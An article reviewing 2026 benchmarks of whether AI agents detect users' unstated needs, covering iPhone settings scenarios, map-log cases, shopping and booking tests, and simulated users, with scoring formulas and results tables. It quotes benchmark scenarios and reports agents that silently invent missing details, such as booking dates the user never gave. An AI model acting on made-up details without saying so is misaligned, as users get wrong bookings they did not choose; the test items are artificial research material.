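In one scenario, the user wants to connect a colleague's AirPods so that they can each listen to a podcast through one earbud. The user's phone is already playing the podcast through the user's own AirPods, and the colleague's AirPods are not yet paired with the phone.

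Stereo sends different sound to each ear, so two people sharing earbuds each miss part of it unless the phone's mono audio setting is on, which mixes the channels. On this phone, mono audio is off. The user doesn't mention this setting or the balance between the ears, which is at 0.85 on a scale from 0 (left) to 1 (right). At that balance, whoever takes the left earbud will hear the podcast much more quietly.

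GPT-5 passed in eight steps. It listed the available devices, paired the colleague's AirPods, checked which device was connected, and switched to the new pair. It then read the audio settings, explaining that people who share earbuds may need mono audio. The settings included mono and balance. GPT-5 turned mono on, moved the balance to 0.5, and restarted the podcast, which had paused when the mono setting changed.

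Across 11 models, 89% turned on mono audio but only 11% also centred the balance. An agent can work out the need for mono audio from general knowledge of earbuds and switch it on without checking anything, but it has to read the balance of 0.85 from the phone. Any agent that checked the mono setting first would have received the balance in the same reply, so those that changed only the mono setting either didn't check it first or saw the 0.85 and left it alone.

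The rubric does not require the agent to restore the audio balance afterwards. A user with weak hearing in one ear may have set it to 0.85 on purpose, and if the agent doesn't restore it, they would later have to work out why their earbuds sounded wrong.

### Three ways to fail

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 runs in which the agent met some of the conditions but not all, and in which it could have found the information it lacked. They describe three patterns:

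- Agents acted without exploring the situation. One user wanted captions during a lecture, and most agents turned them on for the iPhone. The phone was sending its output to an Apple TV in the lecture room, which had its own caption setting. Agents failed to check where the output was going in 73% of scenarios of this type.
- Agents turned on a feature without the other settings it needs. One user wanted the phone's light to flash for calls during a theatre rehearsal. The phone was in silent mode, where the light flashes only if a second setting is on, and agents missed this in 67% of such scenarios.
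- Agents left temporary changes in place. One user wanted less motion on the screen while editing a video, and the calendar showed that the session would end in two hours. Agents made no plan to undo such changes in 64% of requests that implied a time limit.

These rates come from runs that had already gone partly wrong, so they don't show how often agents make the same mistakes overall. Some failures also have more to do with knowledge of iPhones than with whether agents check the user's data. In one scenario, the phone's language is Swahili, which its live captions don't support, and the correct choice under the rubric is British English. Agents missed this in 88% of applicable cases, and the researchers concede that the scenario may test familiarity with Apple's software.

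Successful agents tended to read the relevant settings before changing anything and check the result afterwards, for example by previewing the captions. They also tended to make narrow changes. For a user who couldn't read the small print on a map, opening the magnifier was better than enlarging the text in every app.

### The scores

| Model | Scenarios passed | Average share of conditions met |
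|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-pro | 48.3% | 72.7% |
| GPT-5 | 44.9% | 71.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39.5% | 68.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.5% | 67.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.7% | 62.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 27.3% | 58.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.5% | 53.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5% | 49.4% |

The scores in the second column are much higher than those in the first because a single missed condition fails the whole scenario. If GPT-5.2-pro missed conditions at random, it would pass a scenario with four conditions only about 28% of the time (0.727⁴). It passed 48.3% of scenarios, so its misses must have been concentrated in some of them.

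Newer models did not always do better. GPT-5.1 passed fewer than half as many scenarios as GPT-5, a gap too large to be chance, and GPT-5.2 recovered only part of the loss. Extra reasoning also made little difference, and an agent can't deduce a balance of 0.85 if it never reads the setting. Across the six models tested with a larger reasoning budget, pass rates changed by −3.4 to +1.5 points, with an average of −0.5, well within the uncertainty of the scores.

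### Selecting test items by difficulty

The researchers chose scenarios that models fail, so the best model's pass rate of 48.3% doesn't show how often it would fail ordinary requests. A planning model wrote each draft, and a leading model attempted it. If the attempt succeeded, the planning model had instructions to change the scenario so that the leading model would fail next time. People then refined the drafts, and two experts checked that each hidden requirement was fair and discoverable. Finally, the researchers kept only the scenarios that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed.

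Suppose five models attempt 1,000 everyday requests. All five succeed on 900, all five fail on 20, and they split on the other 80. This last step would keep only those 80. A model that succeeded on half of them would score 50% on the finished test, even though it succeeded on 940 of the original 1,000 requests.

Selecting items in this way is useful because requests that every model handles don't help show which model is better, and including them would make the test more expensive to run. But the selection can also affect the ranking. The researchers were more likely to keep a scenario if one of the models they used as a filter failed it, and they then tested those same models. They name GPT-5 among the filter models but not GPT-5.2-pro, so the 3.4-point lead of GPT-5.2-pro may be partly due to the selection. Li and colleagues avoided this problem with CORE-100 by fixing its scenarios before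 any model had answered.

*Implicit Intelligence* also lacks a version of each scenario in which the user states everything, so nobody can tell whether an agent failed to notice the requirement or would have got the settings wrong anyway. *EnigmaForge* (Eisner, 2026) makes this kind of comparison with logic puzzles hidden in invented letters and receipts. Some versions state the question, and others leave the model to discover it. Claude Opus 5.5 recovered most of the facts overall but solved only 22.0% of the puzzles with no stated question. GPT-6 Astra solved 80.1% of them, about the same as its overall rate. The puzzles contain no personal data, but the results suggest that newer models still differ widely in how well they act on unstated needs.

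The researchers who wrote the phone scenarios also decided what users would expect, and they acknowledge that people of other cultures, ages and technical backgrounds might expect something else. A few of the requirements are debatable. For example, under one rubric, an agent that turns off a user's ocean sounds during reading must turn them back on afterwards, but some users might have forgotten the sounds were playing.

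The agents also couldn't ask the user questions. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter defend this choice by arguing that many agents work in the background, where questions are unwelcome. The restriction isolates the ability to look things up, but it also means that an agent is marked as failing when its best move would have been to ask a short question. By contrast, *iPrefBench* (2026) distinguishes between details an agent can infer from a user's history and details it has to ask about.

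### Needs reconstructed from map searches

One alternative to having authors imagine what users want is to work it out from what users did. Bai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MapSatisfyBench*, took this approach with anonymised logs from Amap, Alibaba's map service. They produced 500 cases in three steps:

1. They restored the full need behind a request from what the user did before and after it.
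2. They compared this need with the words of the request to identify what the user had left out.
3. They kept only the omissions for which some evidence existed before the assistant replied.

The third step makes the test fair because the agent has access to the user's profile and the day's earlier searches, but not to where the user will drive ten minutes later. Language models drafted the annotations, and people reviewed them.

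In one case, a user in Ningbo asks at ten in the evening to go to a charging station near MixC, a shopping centre. The records support three further needs. The user has just rejected some results and mentioned a station with a car park. The user also drives on 85.2% of local trips and often picks the brand TELD, which accounts for 38 of 94 recent actions involving charging brands.

Each need *i* has a weight *wᵢ*, which is larger when the evidence is stronger. The driving weight, for example, is 0.852 × 0.8 × 1.2, or about 0.82, where 0.8 is the reduction for a routine habit and 1.2 the increase for strong support in the current session. If *cᵢ* is how well the answer meets the need, from 0 to 1, the score for unstated needs is

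Score = Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The weights here are 1.2 for the car park, 0.82 for driving and 0.49 for the brand, TELD. An agent that gives a driving route to a station in a car park but ignores the brand scores 2.02 / 2.51, or about 0.80. Unlike the phone test, this method gives credit for a partly suitable answer. Bai and colleagues' "hard" needs correspond to hidden constraints and their "soft" needs to preferences, but missing even a hard need lowers the average without failing the whole answer.

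The table gives results for some of the 12 models without extended thinking. The last column measures the overlap between the tools an agent used and those it needed, so unnecessary calls also lower it.

| Model | Stated needs met | Unstated needs met | Tool choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.5% | 71.7% | 49.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 90.9% | 70.2% | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.3 | 92.7% | 67.4% | 44.4% |
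| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 53.8% | 40.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | 60.8% | 36.4% | 28.6% |

All the models rarely used the tool that reads the user's profile. A request for a route clearly requires the navigation tool but doesn't mention anything that would require the profile. The agents could ask questions in this test, and they took more turns than human experts had judged reasonable. Bai and colleagues interpret the extra turns as a sign that the agents tended to ask for facts they could have looked up.

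But failing to look explains only part of the shortfall. When the researchers put the profile and a summary of past behaviour directly into the prompt, the score for unstated needs rose by only 2.6% for Qwen3.6 Plus and 3.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, relative to their earlier scores with thinking on. Gemini still reached only 67.1%. The experiment probably understates how much a profile would help an assistant that starts with no information about the user, because these agents already had the user's activity from the same day, which may have contained much of the useful evidence.

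Extended thinking improved all three map agents tested with it, unlike the phone agents. This may be because the map agents started with the time, the user's location and the day's activity in the prompt, so they had something to reason about.

### What a log can prove about a need

The map cases have the advantage of using real requests and drawing the extra needs from the behaviour of the person who made each one. But a log only records what people chose, so we have to guess why. The Ningbo user may pick TELD because its chargers work well, or because it has the most stations nearby. What users do after a request also depends on the options the app showed them, so the log can't show whether a user would have preferred a station the app never listed.

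It is easier to disprove a requirement from a user's logs than to prove one. The Ningbo user doesn't drive on 14.8% of local trips, so a car isn't essential for getting around. Driving on every trip would not have proved that a car was essential. Suppose a traveller's last five hotels all had step-free access. If half of all hotels have it, that would happen by chance about 3% of the time, which suggests the traveller had a reason for choosing them. But they may use a wheelchair, or may just like large modern hotels. A single stay at a hotel without step-free access would be good evidence that they could manage without it at the time, though an injury since then could have changed that.

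This uncertainty makes it harder to tell constraints from preferences. The annotators marked the car park as a soft need, although the user had just turned down the earlier results and may not have accepted a station without one. Bai and colleagues multiply the scores for stated and unstated needs and call the result the probability that the user would accept the response. They didn't ask any users whether they would accept it, so the result is better read as a score than as a probability.

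By design, the method's third step also excludes any need that left no trace in the data, such as a new injury or a guest's allergy that nobody has typed. *KnowU-Bench* (2026) instead starts with a written profile of a simulated user and gives the agent only a log of that user's activity. The researchers can be certain what the user needs only because they wrote the profile themselves.

### Who had to bring it up?

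*π-BENCH* (2026), from May, measures how much of the work of finding requirements an agent leaves to the user. Its 100 tasks belong to five simulated people: a researcher, a marketer, a law trainee, a pharmacist and a financier. Each has 20 sessions with the agent in a shared workspace, so files and decisions carry over. The tasks contain 524 "hidden intents", which include both constraints and preferences, and each ends up with one of three labels:

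- "Completed" means that the agent met the requirement before the user mentioned it.
- "Inferred" means that the agent asked a question aimed at the requirement and the user answered. Despite the name, the agent did not have to infer anything.
- "Provided" means that the user had to volunteer it.

| Model | Completed | Inferred | Provided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 63.2% | 10.5% | 26.4% |
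| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60.6% | 11.2% | 28.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 56.8% | 12.3% | 30.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 44.3% | 9.9% | 45.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.3% | 8.4% | 47.4% |

The proactivity score is the share of a task's hidden intents that the agent either completed or asked about. GPT-5.4 had the highest average score across tasks, at 67.0%, but Qwen3.6 Plus leads in the pooled figures above, partly because the pharmacist's tasks contain 195 of the 524 intents.

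A separate checklist measures the quality of the finished work. A passive agent can still do well on it because the simulated user eventually supplies everything the agent has missed. Kimi K2.5 met 61.6% of the checklist and GPT-5.4 met 65.6%, but Kimi's proactivity score was only 43.1%. Most of the difference between the two is therefore not visible in the finished documents.

In one task, which is close to an ordinary recommendation, the researcher asked for a week of meals costing 20 to 30 yuan each. In an earlier session, they had told the agent their height, weight, body fat and plan to gain muscle. DeepSeek V3.2's first plan met the budget but ignored these details, so the researcher had to repeat them. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned the muscle-gain plan in its first reply and chose high-protein meals. But the researcher still had to ask for the nutritional values and a substitute for each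 meal, although they had previously shown that they liked backup options.

To measure how much the earlier sessions helped, the researchers removed them and reran the final task of each linked group. Proactivity fell from 78.5% to 64.9% for GPT-5.4, from 64.8% to 59.7% for MiniMax M2.7, and from 61.9% to 52.1% for DeepSeek V3.2. The checklist score fell by only 2.5 points on average. So the agents used past sessions, but they resolved more than half of the hidden intents without them, by guessing, asking or reading the task's own material. A high proactivity score is therefore weak evidence that an agent searches a user's records well.

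GPT-5.4 was one of the models tested, but it also simulated the user and did much of the grading, which might have favoured it. Human experts who checked 120 runs disagreed with only 1.48% of the labels for hidden intents, so any bias in the labelling was probably small. A simulated user who patiently supplies every missing requirement is also not very realistic, since a real user might give up or accept a poor result.

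### Using the record, and trusting it

Later tests suggest that assistants still miss relevant records. *LifeVal* (November 2026) tested five OpenAI models, from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6 Astra, on 169 personalised consumer tasks. Incorrect information or recommendations were the type of failure that varied least across the models, which often missed key facts in the user's personal conversations. In *P-ContextBench* (2026), models often retrieved relevant evidence but failed to work out the complete fact from it. Some then acted too cautiously, and others took too much risk. Shopping agents face the same task when a requirement is in the customer's profile, as in EComAgentBench.

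Developers can reduce how often an agent must think to check the user's data. *Leto* (2026) describes a memory system that rewrites a short profile of the user between conversations and places it at the start of the next one. The agent would then know about the wheelchair before the user mentioned a hotel. But such a profile has to be short, so whoever or whatever writes it must decide what to leave out before knowing what the user will ask.

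A profile can also contain things the user never said. In a case from *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026), an assistant made a suggestion, and the user ignored it and asked when their passport would expire. The memory software saved the suggestion as the user's preference. In another case, the user had accepted a suggestion but explicitly restricted it. When the researchers put the suggestion into memory without the restriction, all three agents they tested went ahead with a booking that required a $95 non-refundable deposit.

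Even an accurate record can go out of date. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) found that missing information accounted for only 22% of one text-based memory system's failures, and concluded that agents also need to judge whether evidence is current and whether the user would welcome action. For example, a travel profile may still list step-free access because the user was on crutches two years ago. Filtering by it would needlessly rule out many hotels for this user, but ignoring the same entry in a wheelchair user's profile could lead the assistant to recommend a hotel they can't get into.

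## Do assistants ask for what only the user can tell them?

An assistant can learn a private constraint, such as a guest's allergy, only by asking or by making a suggestion and seeing how the user reacts. Researchers often study this with shopping and booking tasks, because they can check the final choice against a list of requirements. In tests from 2026, assistants left many necessary questions unasked, and the ones that asked the most questions did not choose the best products.

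### A shopper who answers only when asked

*EComAgentBench* (Du, Li and Zhang, 2026) contains 662 shopping tasks built from real Amazon products and reviews. In each task, the agent searches a catalogue of 3.7 million products, most of them electronics or related goods, and must recommend exactly one. It can take up to 100 steps and ask the shopper up to 10 questions.

Each task has about ten conditions. On average, six are in the shopper's request, two are in a profile that the agent must open with a tool, and two are revealed by the shopper only if the agent asks. According to its instructions, all three sources contain requirements, and missing any requirement makes the answer wrong. An agent passes if it recommends the target product or another product that meets every condition.

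In one task, the shopper wants a foldable wireless charger with an "older one-way trapezoidal cord connector", which means micro USB. According to the profile, the charger must also be black and work with smartphones. The assistant has to ask to find out that the shopper wants a USB connection and an average rating of at least 3.5 stars.

The shopper is a script that gives a fixed answer when a question contains certain keywords. GPT-5.4's first four questions got no useful reply, even though in one it asked whether the charger should use micro USB or USB-C. It then asked whether reviews had to mention charging a phone upright, and the script replied with the minimum star rating because "reviews" was a keyword. GPT-5.4 never learned about the USB requirement, but it passed because the charger that met the other requirements also met that one.

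The script seems to recognise most sensible questions. Du and colleagues checked 651 questions clearly aimed at a requirement the shopper had not yet revealed, and the script missed only 24 of them (3.7%). But the script can't confirm an agent's interpretation of the request. GPT-5.4 had begun by asking whether the trapezoidal connector meant micro USB, which a real shopper could have answered.

### What the shopping scores measure

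The three middle columns of the table show the share of conditions that each model met, according to where the condition was.

| Model | Tasks passed | In the request | In the profile | Revealed only if asked | Questions per task | Runs finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.1% | 80.6% | 72.8% | 68.6% | 0.3 | 84.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.0% | 88.1% | 69.8% | 70.9% | 3.8 | 99.4% |
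| Kimi K2.6 | 46.4% | 79.9% | 63.2% | 64.1% | 0.5 | 88.7% |
| GPT-5 | 39.6% | 85.7% | 58.6% | 64.9% | 2.6 | 97.7% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 36.6% | 83.5% | 57.3% | 59.9% | 1.4 | 95.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 31.6% | 82.1% | 56.6% | 60.2% | 3.1 | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 19.5% | 68.8% | 43.1% | 45.4% | 2.0 | 100.0% |

All seven models met more of the conditions stated in the request than of those in the user's profile or those the user revealed only when asked. Almost every model opened the profile, so the models often read a condition there and then failed to apply it. The comparison is imprecise because Du and colleagues did not test the same condition in all three places, and the request contains some of the easiest conditions, such as that the product must be a wireless charger.

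The column for conditions that the shopper reveals only if asked is a weak measure of asking. Opus 4.6 questioned the shopper in at most a fifth of tasks, yet met 68.6% of these conditions. This is possible because the target product meets every condition, and an agent can often identify that product from the request and profile alone. A better test of asking would have several products that meet all the visible conditions, so that only a question could separate them.

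Indirect wording had a larger effect than the number of conditions. On average, the seven models passed 51.8% of tasks when at most one condition was implicit, like the trapezoidal connector, 36.1% when two were, and 27.2% when three or more were. Tasks with more conditions overall were no harder. The models passed 34.8% of those with eight or nine conditions and 43.4% of those with eleven or more. An explicit condition gives the agent another term to search for, but the agent must work out what an implicit one means before it is of much use.

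### Ask first or search first?

GPT-5.4 asked a question in every task, on average 6% of the way through the run. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini also tended to ask early. Opus 4.6, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7 ran about 15 to 17 searches per task and, if they asked at all, asked their first question around halfway through.

An agent that asks before searching doesn't yet know how the available products differ, so it may ask about colour when every suitable charger is black. Searching first helps an agent ask about the features that matter, but Opus 4.6 usually made a recommendation after searching without asking anything.

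Long searches also caused Opus 4.6 to run out of steps before recommending anything in 15.4% of tasks, and all the conditions in those tasks counted as missed. In the runs it finished, it met about 81% of the conditions that required a question (68.6 / 84.6), compared with 71% for GPT-5.4, which almost always made a recommendation.

This doesn't show that searching first is better, since the models also differ in ability. MiniMax M2.7 searched about as much as Opus 4.6 and asked more questions, but passed only 36.6% of tasks. A fairer comparison would test the same model with each set of instructions.

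*τ-Rec* (Narasimhan and Narasimhan, 2026) tests more directly what happens when users hold back their requirements, using 60 recommendation tasks and a catalogue of 153 recent films. In some tasks, the simulated user states every constraint at the start. In others, the user reveals at least one constraint only when asked about it. In the hardest tasks, the user never states one of the constraints and just turns down films that violate it.

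Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 92.3% of the tasks in which the user stated every requirement, 52.3% of those that required a question, and 23.3% of those with a constraint the user never stated. GPT-5.4 with extended thinking passed 89.1%, 51.6% and 33.3%. Every model averaged fewer than two rounds of messages with the user before recommending a film, which left little room to discover anything. The groups contain only 13, 32 and 15 tasks, and the tasks differ in other ways, so the exact gaps between groups are uncertain.

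The models were also inconsistent. Narasimhan and Narasimhan ran each task four times and calculated the chance that an agent would succeed in all of *k* attempts:

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here *n* is the number of trials, *c* is the number that succeeded, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* trials from *n*. A task that the model completes in three of four trials contributes 0.75 to pass^1, 0.5 to pass^2 and 0 to pass^4. The best model, DeepSeek V4 Flash with maximum thinking, scored 57.1% on pass^1 but 35.0% on pass^4. So one user could easily get a suitable film while another with the same request gets an unsuitable one.

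### Counting necessary and unnecessary questions

A good assistant also has to avoid questions it could answer for itself. *iPrefBench*, published in October 2026 by researchers at Apple and Ohio State University, scores agents both on avoiding these questions and on asking for what only the user knows. Its 130 tasks take place on a simulated iPhone, and the agent receives a history of 3,051 things the user has done. If the user says "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", the agent can find the restaurant in the history, but only the user knows the time and the number of guests.

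The researchers count the facts that only the user could supply, and compare them with what the agent requested:

Recall = needed facts the agent obtained / all needed facts

Precision = needed facts the agent obtained / all requests for information

An agent that asks for the time, the number of guests and the name of the restaurant has a recall of 100% and a precision of 67%. One that asks only for the time has a recall of 50% and a precision of 100%.

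| Model | Tasks passed | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.7% | 44.2% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.2% | 25.7% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.2% | 23.9% | 77.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 36.2% | 15.9% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30.0% | 10.6% | 70.6% |
| Qwen 3.8-27B | 26.2% | 21.2% | 70.6% |

Even Claude Opus 5 obtained fewer than half of the facts it needed. It completed 91.6% of the required actions on the phone, such as creating a reservation, but often with the wrong details.

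The researchers read failed runs by Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.8-27B and found two ways of failing to ask. In a silent guess, the agent notices that a detail is missing and makes one up. Qwen often considered in its written reasoning whether to ask, then justified guessing instead. In a silent default, the agent never notices that there is a decision to make. For example, one agent booked a round trip using the dates the app had already filled in, though the user had given none. The two failures probably need different remedies, since an agent that doesn't notice a decision can't consider whether to ask about it.

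Agents asked 2.3 times as often when the user's preferred option was unavailable. An unavailable restaurant interrupts the task, but a missing number of guests may not if the booking form already has a number filled in. This is consistent with AM-Bench, where agents seldom asked about missing constraints that didn't stop them from finishing.

Giving agents more of the user's history didn't help them recognise when to ask, and may have made them too confident. With more history, Qwen 3.8-27B inferred more preferences correctly, but its recall in recognising when to ask fell from 33.6% to 21.2%.

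The researchers added a stage before the task in which the agent had to look for gaps that the history could not fill and ask about them. With this stage, Claude Sonnet 5's recall rose from 25.7% to 85.0% and the share of tasks it passed rose from 39.2% to 53.8%, but its precision fell from 60.4% to 42.5%.

The tasks contain 0.89 needed facts on average, so over 100 tasks Claude Sonnet 5 would normally obtain about 23 of the 89 needed facts and make 15 unnecessary requests. With the extra stage, it would obtain about 76 facts and make 102 unnecessary requests. People may accept one unnecessary request per task to get a trip booked on the right dates, but it would quickly become annoying in an assistant they use dozens of times a day.

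### Reluctant agreement

Users also reveal requirements by how they respond to a suggestion. *Hear2Act* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) tested whether assistants keep asking when the user sounds unsure. In each of its 480 scenarios, a simulated user has one hard constraint, one strong preference and one moderate preference, but states none of them at the start. For example, a user who asks for a cheap flight will accept only a nonstop one, would much prefer a short journey, and would quite like to travel by day.

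The assistant chooses from 11 options. There is one for each possible combination of meeting or missing the three needs, which makes eight. A ninth also meets all three needs but is worse in some other way, and the last two break a requirement in the original request. Only the best option counts as a success, so a random pick succeeds 9% of the time.

The user always rejects an option that breaks the hard constraint. When an option misses only a preference, the test has two versions of the user's reply. In one, the user says the flight could work but they would prefer to travel during the day. In the other, they just say "That could work..." in a hesitant voice.

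Given only a transcript, five text models chose the best option 66.4% of the time when the user stated the preference in words, and 26.9% of the time when only the user's voice revealed a problem. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 75.5% and 50.3%. Because the user always says so when an option breaks a hard constraint, most of the failures probably left the user with a usable flight at an inconvenient time. The scores would be higher if missing a moderate preference counted as a partial success.

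Liu and colleagues then labeled each transcript to show whether the user was still dissatisfied. In the hesitant version, average success rose from 26.9% to 63.7%. The models asked 4.3 questions per conversation, up from 1.8, and settled on an inferior option in 26.7% of conversations, down from 69.7%.

The improvement depended on asking at the right time. The researchers also tried incorrect labels on 48 of the scenarios. The models used about the same share of their turns to ask questions, but the success rate ranged from 35.4% to 53.3%, compared with 68.1% with correct labels.

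Hearing the user's voice made almost no difference to two older audio models. They succeeded 14.3% of the time with only a transcript and 15.1% when they also had the recording. Their success rate rose to 39.6% when they first had to write down whether the user sounded satisfied. One of them, Qwen2.5-Omni, had recognised the tone correctly 85% of the time in a separate test, so it could detect the hesitation but did not act on it. The voices were synthetic, and real hesitation may be harder to recognise.

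### When the shopper's requirements change

Users can also change their requirements during a conversation, so an earlier answer may no longer hold. *RealWorldShop* (Yang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) simulates customers who do this. One asks for something useful for the kitchen, then mentions that space is short, rejects an appliance as too large, changes the budget, and finally wants a set of products that work together. Kimi K2.6 plays the customer, and GPT-5.5 judges whether the conversation reaches a sound purchase decision within 30 replies. The products come from a catalogue of 3.28 million real items.

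GPT-5 succeeded in 71% of conversations, Kimi K2.6 in 67%, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 38% each. The judge also rated each conversation from 0 to 2 on several skills. The seven general models averaged 1.37 for asking clarifying questions, but only 0.78 for keeping track of what the customer had said and 0.67 for updating constraints.

When simulated customers gave up before deciding, the average rating for clarifying questions was slightly lower than in the other conversations (1.25 versus 1.43), but the rating for keeping track was much lower (0.23 versus 0.98). Yang and colleagues conclude that customers leave mainly because the agent forgets or ignores what they have already said, and less because it asks poor questions. The ratings alone can't establish this, because the judge saw how each conversation ended and may have given the failed ones lower ratings for that reason.

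An experiment with the researchers' own shopping agent gives better evidence. The agent keeps a list of current requirements, rejected products and conclusions that later messages overturned. It succeeded in 82% of conversations, and in 61% when the researchers removed the component that maintains this list. Both figures come from the same simulated customer and judge, so the gain might differ with real shoppers.

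Impatient, sceptical and hurried customers left early in 27% to 32% of conversations, compared with 12% to 19% for more tolerant ones. These rates depend on Kimi K2.6's estimate of how long an impatient shopper would wait.

### Do simulated users behave like people?

Simulated users, whether scripts or language models, answer the tenth question as readily as the first unless someone instructs them to be impatient. They also work from a complete list of requirements, while real users may not know the answer to a question. Several researchers have compared simulated users with real ones, mostly in customer service.

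In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 language models play the customer in the same 165 tasks from τ-bench, which tests how well an agent handles requests from airline passengers and online shoppers. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time.

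Simulated customers tended to give all their details at once, including their full name, email address and order number. People were more likely to write "Hi, I need help with a return under Sarah" and wait for a reply. They sent short messages 29.0% of the time, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o, and used polite language about a third as often. They were also more willing to complain when something went wrong.

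Zhou's simulated customers were easy to serve because they volunteered information. The simulated users in EComAgentBench and iPrefBench don't, so it would be a mistake to subtract 14 points from every score in this section. In one respect they are harder to serve than people. Du's scripted shopper never comments on a product, while a real shopper who sees a white charger will probably say that they wanted a black one. On the other hand, a real shopper might abandon the conversation after three questions. Nobody has run these two tests with people, so the overall effect of using simulated users is unknown.

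Results with simulated customers can also be misleading about which tasks are difficult. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on 18 of τ-bench's shopping tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels, with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. With Americans, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had failed all five runs with a simulated customer, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three of five.

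Part of the first gap could be chance, because some tasks that fail five times in a row would succeed on a sixth attempt with the same simulated customer. Chance is less likely to explain the second gap. The agent averaged 67.8% on all the shopping tasks, so a repeat of those runs should have scored about 60% or slightly more. But each level has only three tasks, so one unusual task could shift the result considerably.

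The agent also served some people worse than others. It succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%. A test with a single simulated customer would not show this difference. The same agent's score also changed with the model that played the customer, from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

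Simulated shoppers are particularly poor at predicting what a given person will buy. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, had 40 people shop with Amazon's assistant Rufus, then had language models repeat the tasks using those people's profiles. The simulated shoppers took a similar number of turns to their human counterparts and usually agreed with them on whether to buy, but chose the same product only about 2% of the time. That figure exaggerates the difference in taste, because a large shop has many near-identical items and people might not choose the same product twice either. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a simulated shopper's choice as evidence of what its human counterpart wants.

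The people in the two τ-bench studies were also playing a part. Written instructions told them what to ask for, so they knew what they wanted better than most shoppers do. In *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026), 897 paid participants looked for clothes and shoes as if shopping for themselves. Their 4,146 conversations averaged only 3.6 exchanges. GPT-5.4 averaged 3.8 questions per task in EComAgentBench, enough to take up an entire conversation of that length.

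Meshi and colleagues at Google sent about a fifth of the shopping tasks to an assistant they had designed to be confusing and unhelpful. They wanted to see whether simulated shoppers would react as people did, with more frustration and less satisfaction. All three simulated shoppers were noticeably unrealistic, but the two that drew on real conversations adapted more realistically to the bad assistant than the third, which relied only on written instructions.

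Better instructions may not be enough to make simulated customers behave like real ones. Zhou and colleagues rewrote the prompt for one simulated customer, GPT-5 mini, to match the people they had observed more closely. Some behaviors became more realistic, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

Human judgement isn't a perfect standard either. In Zhou's study, people considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the automatic check had marked as failures. Some had probably accepted a reasonable solution that the check didn't allow. Others may not have known that the agent had changed the wrong order, because they could see only the conversation.

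### Shopping assistants now in use

Some products now routinely ask. OpenAI's *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025) describes a feature that asks about things like the budget, who the product is for and which features the user cares about. It then searches the web for several minutes and produces a buyer's guide. During the search, it shows possible products that the user can mark as "Not interested" or "More like this", which can reveal requirements that the opening questions missed. The feature can also use what ChatGPT remembers from earlier conversations.

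The feature launched on 24 November 2025 with a version of GPT-5 mini that OpenAI had trained for shopping. OpenAI tested it on difficult requests with many constraints and calculated the share of recommended products that met the user's requirements. This measures how well the model satisfies requirements it already has, but not whether its questions uncover the ones a user leaves out.

Ptacek reports in *The Form Before the Answer* that by October 2026, questions had become common in ChatGPT's ordinary answers to shoppers. Ptacek runs Rankscale, which sells brands a service for tracking how they appear in AI answers. Rankscale collected 7,313 answers to 765 buying prompts in Germany, the UK and the US, and 79.4% of the answers included a form for the user to complete. Budget appeared in 87.1% of the forms and brand in 0.4%.

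ChatGPT had already filled in every answer on 86.5% of the forms. A prefilled form is closer to a stated assumption than a question. A user in a hurry may accept a budget they never chose, much as the iPrefBench agent accepted the app's travel dates. A shopper with an unusual requirement also has to notice that it is missing from the form.

Retailers tend to publish figures about sales. City News Service's *In an Age of AI Shopping Assistants, Conventional Wisdom Prevails* cites Amazon data showing that shoppers who click a sponsored prompt in Alexa for Shopping, Amazon's current assistant, go on to buy something 48% more often than those who don't. People who click were probably readier to buy already, so the assistant may have caused little of the difference. A purchase also doesn't show that the product suited the buyer.

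Shoppers seem to doubt AI recommendations. City News Service also reports a survey with 4,308 responses that the Shanghai Consumer Council released in June 2026. About 85% of respondents had tried AI features for choosing products, but only 16% believed that the recommendations accurately matched their needs. The council collected the responses through its own WeChat account, so people with complaints may have been more likely to take part.

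For now, ChatGPT users complete their purchases on the retailer's site or app. OpenAI tested a checkout inside ChatGPT in the United States, but Exame's *A IA encontra mesmo o menor preço?* (2026) reports that the company ended the feature in March 2026. The product page gives shoppers another chance to notice a problem before paying. They will probably see that a charger is the wrong colour, but they may not think to check whether it fits their phone.

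## What if the user does not yet know what matters?

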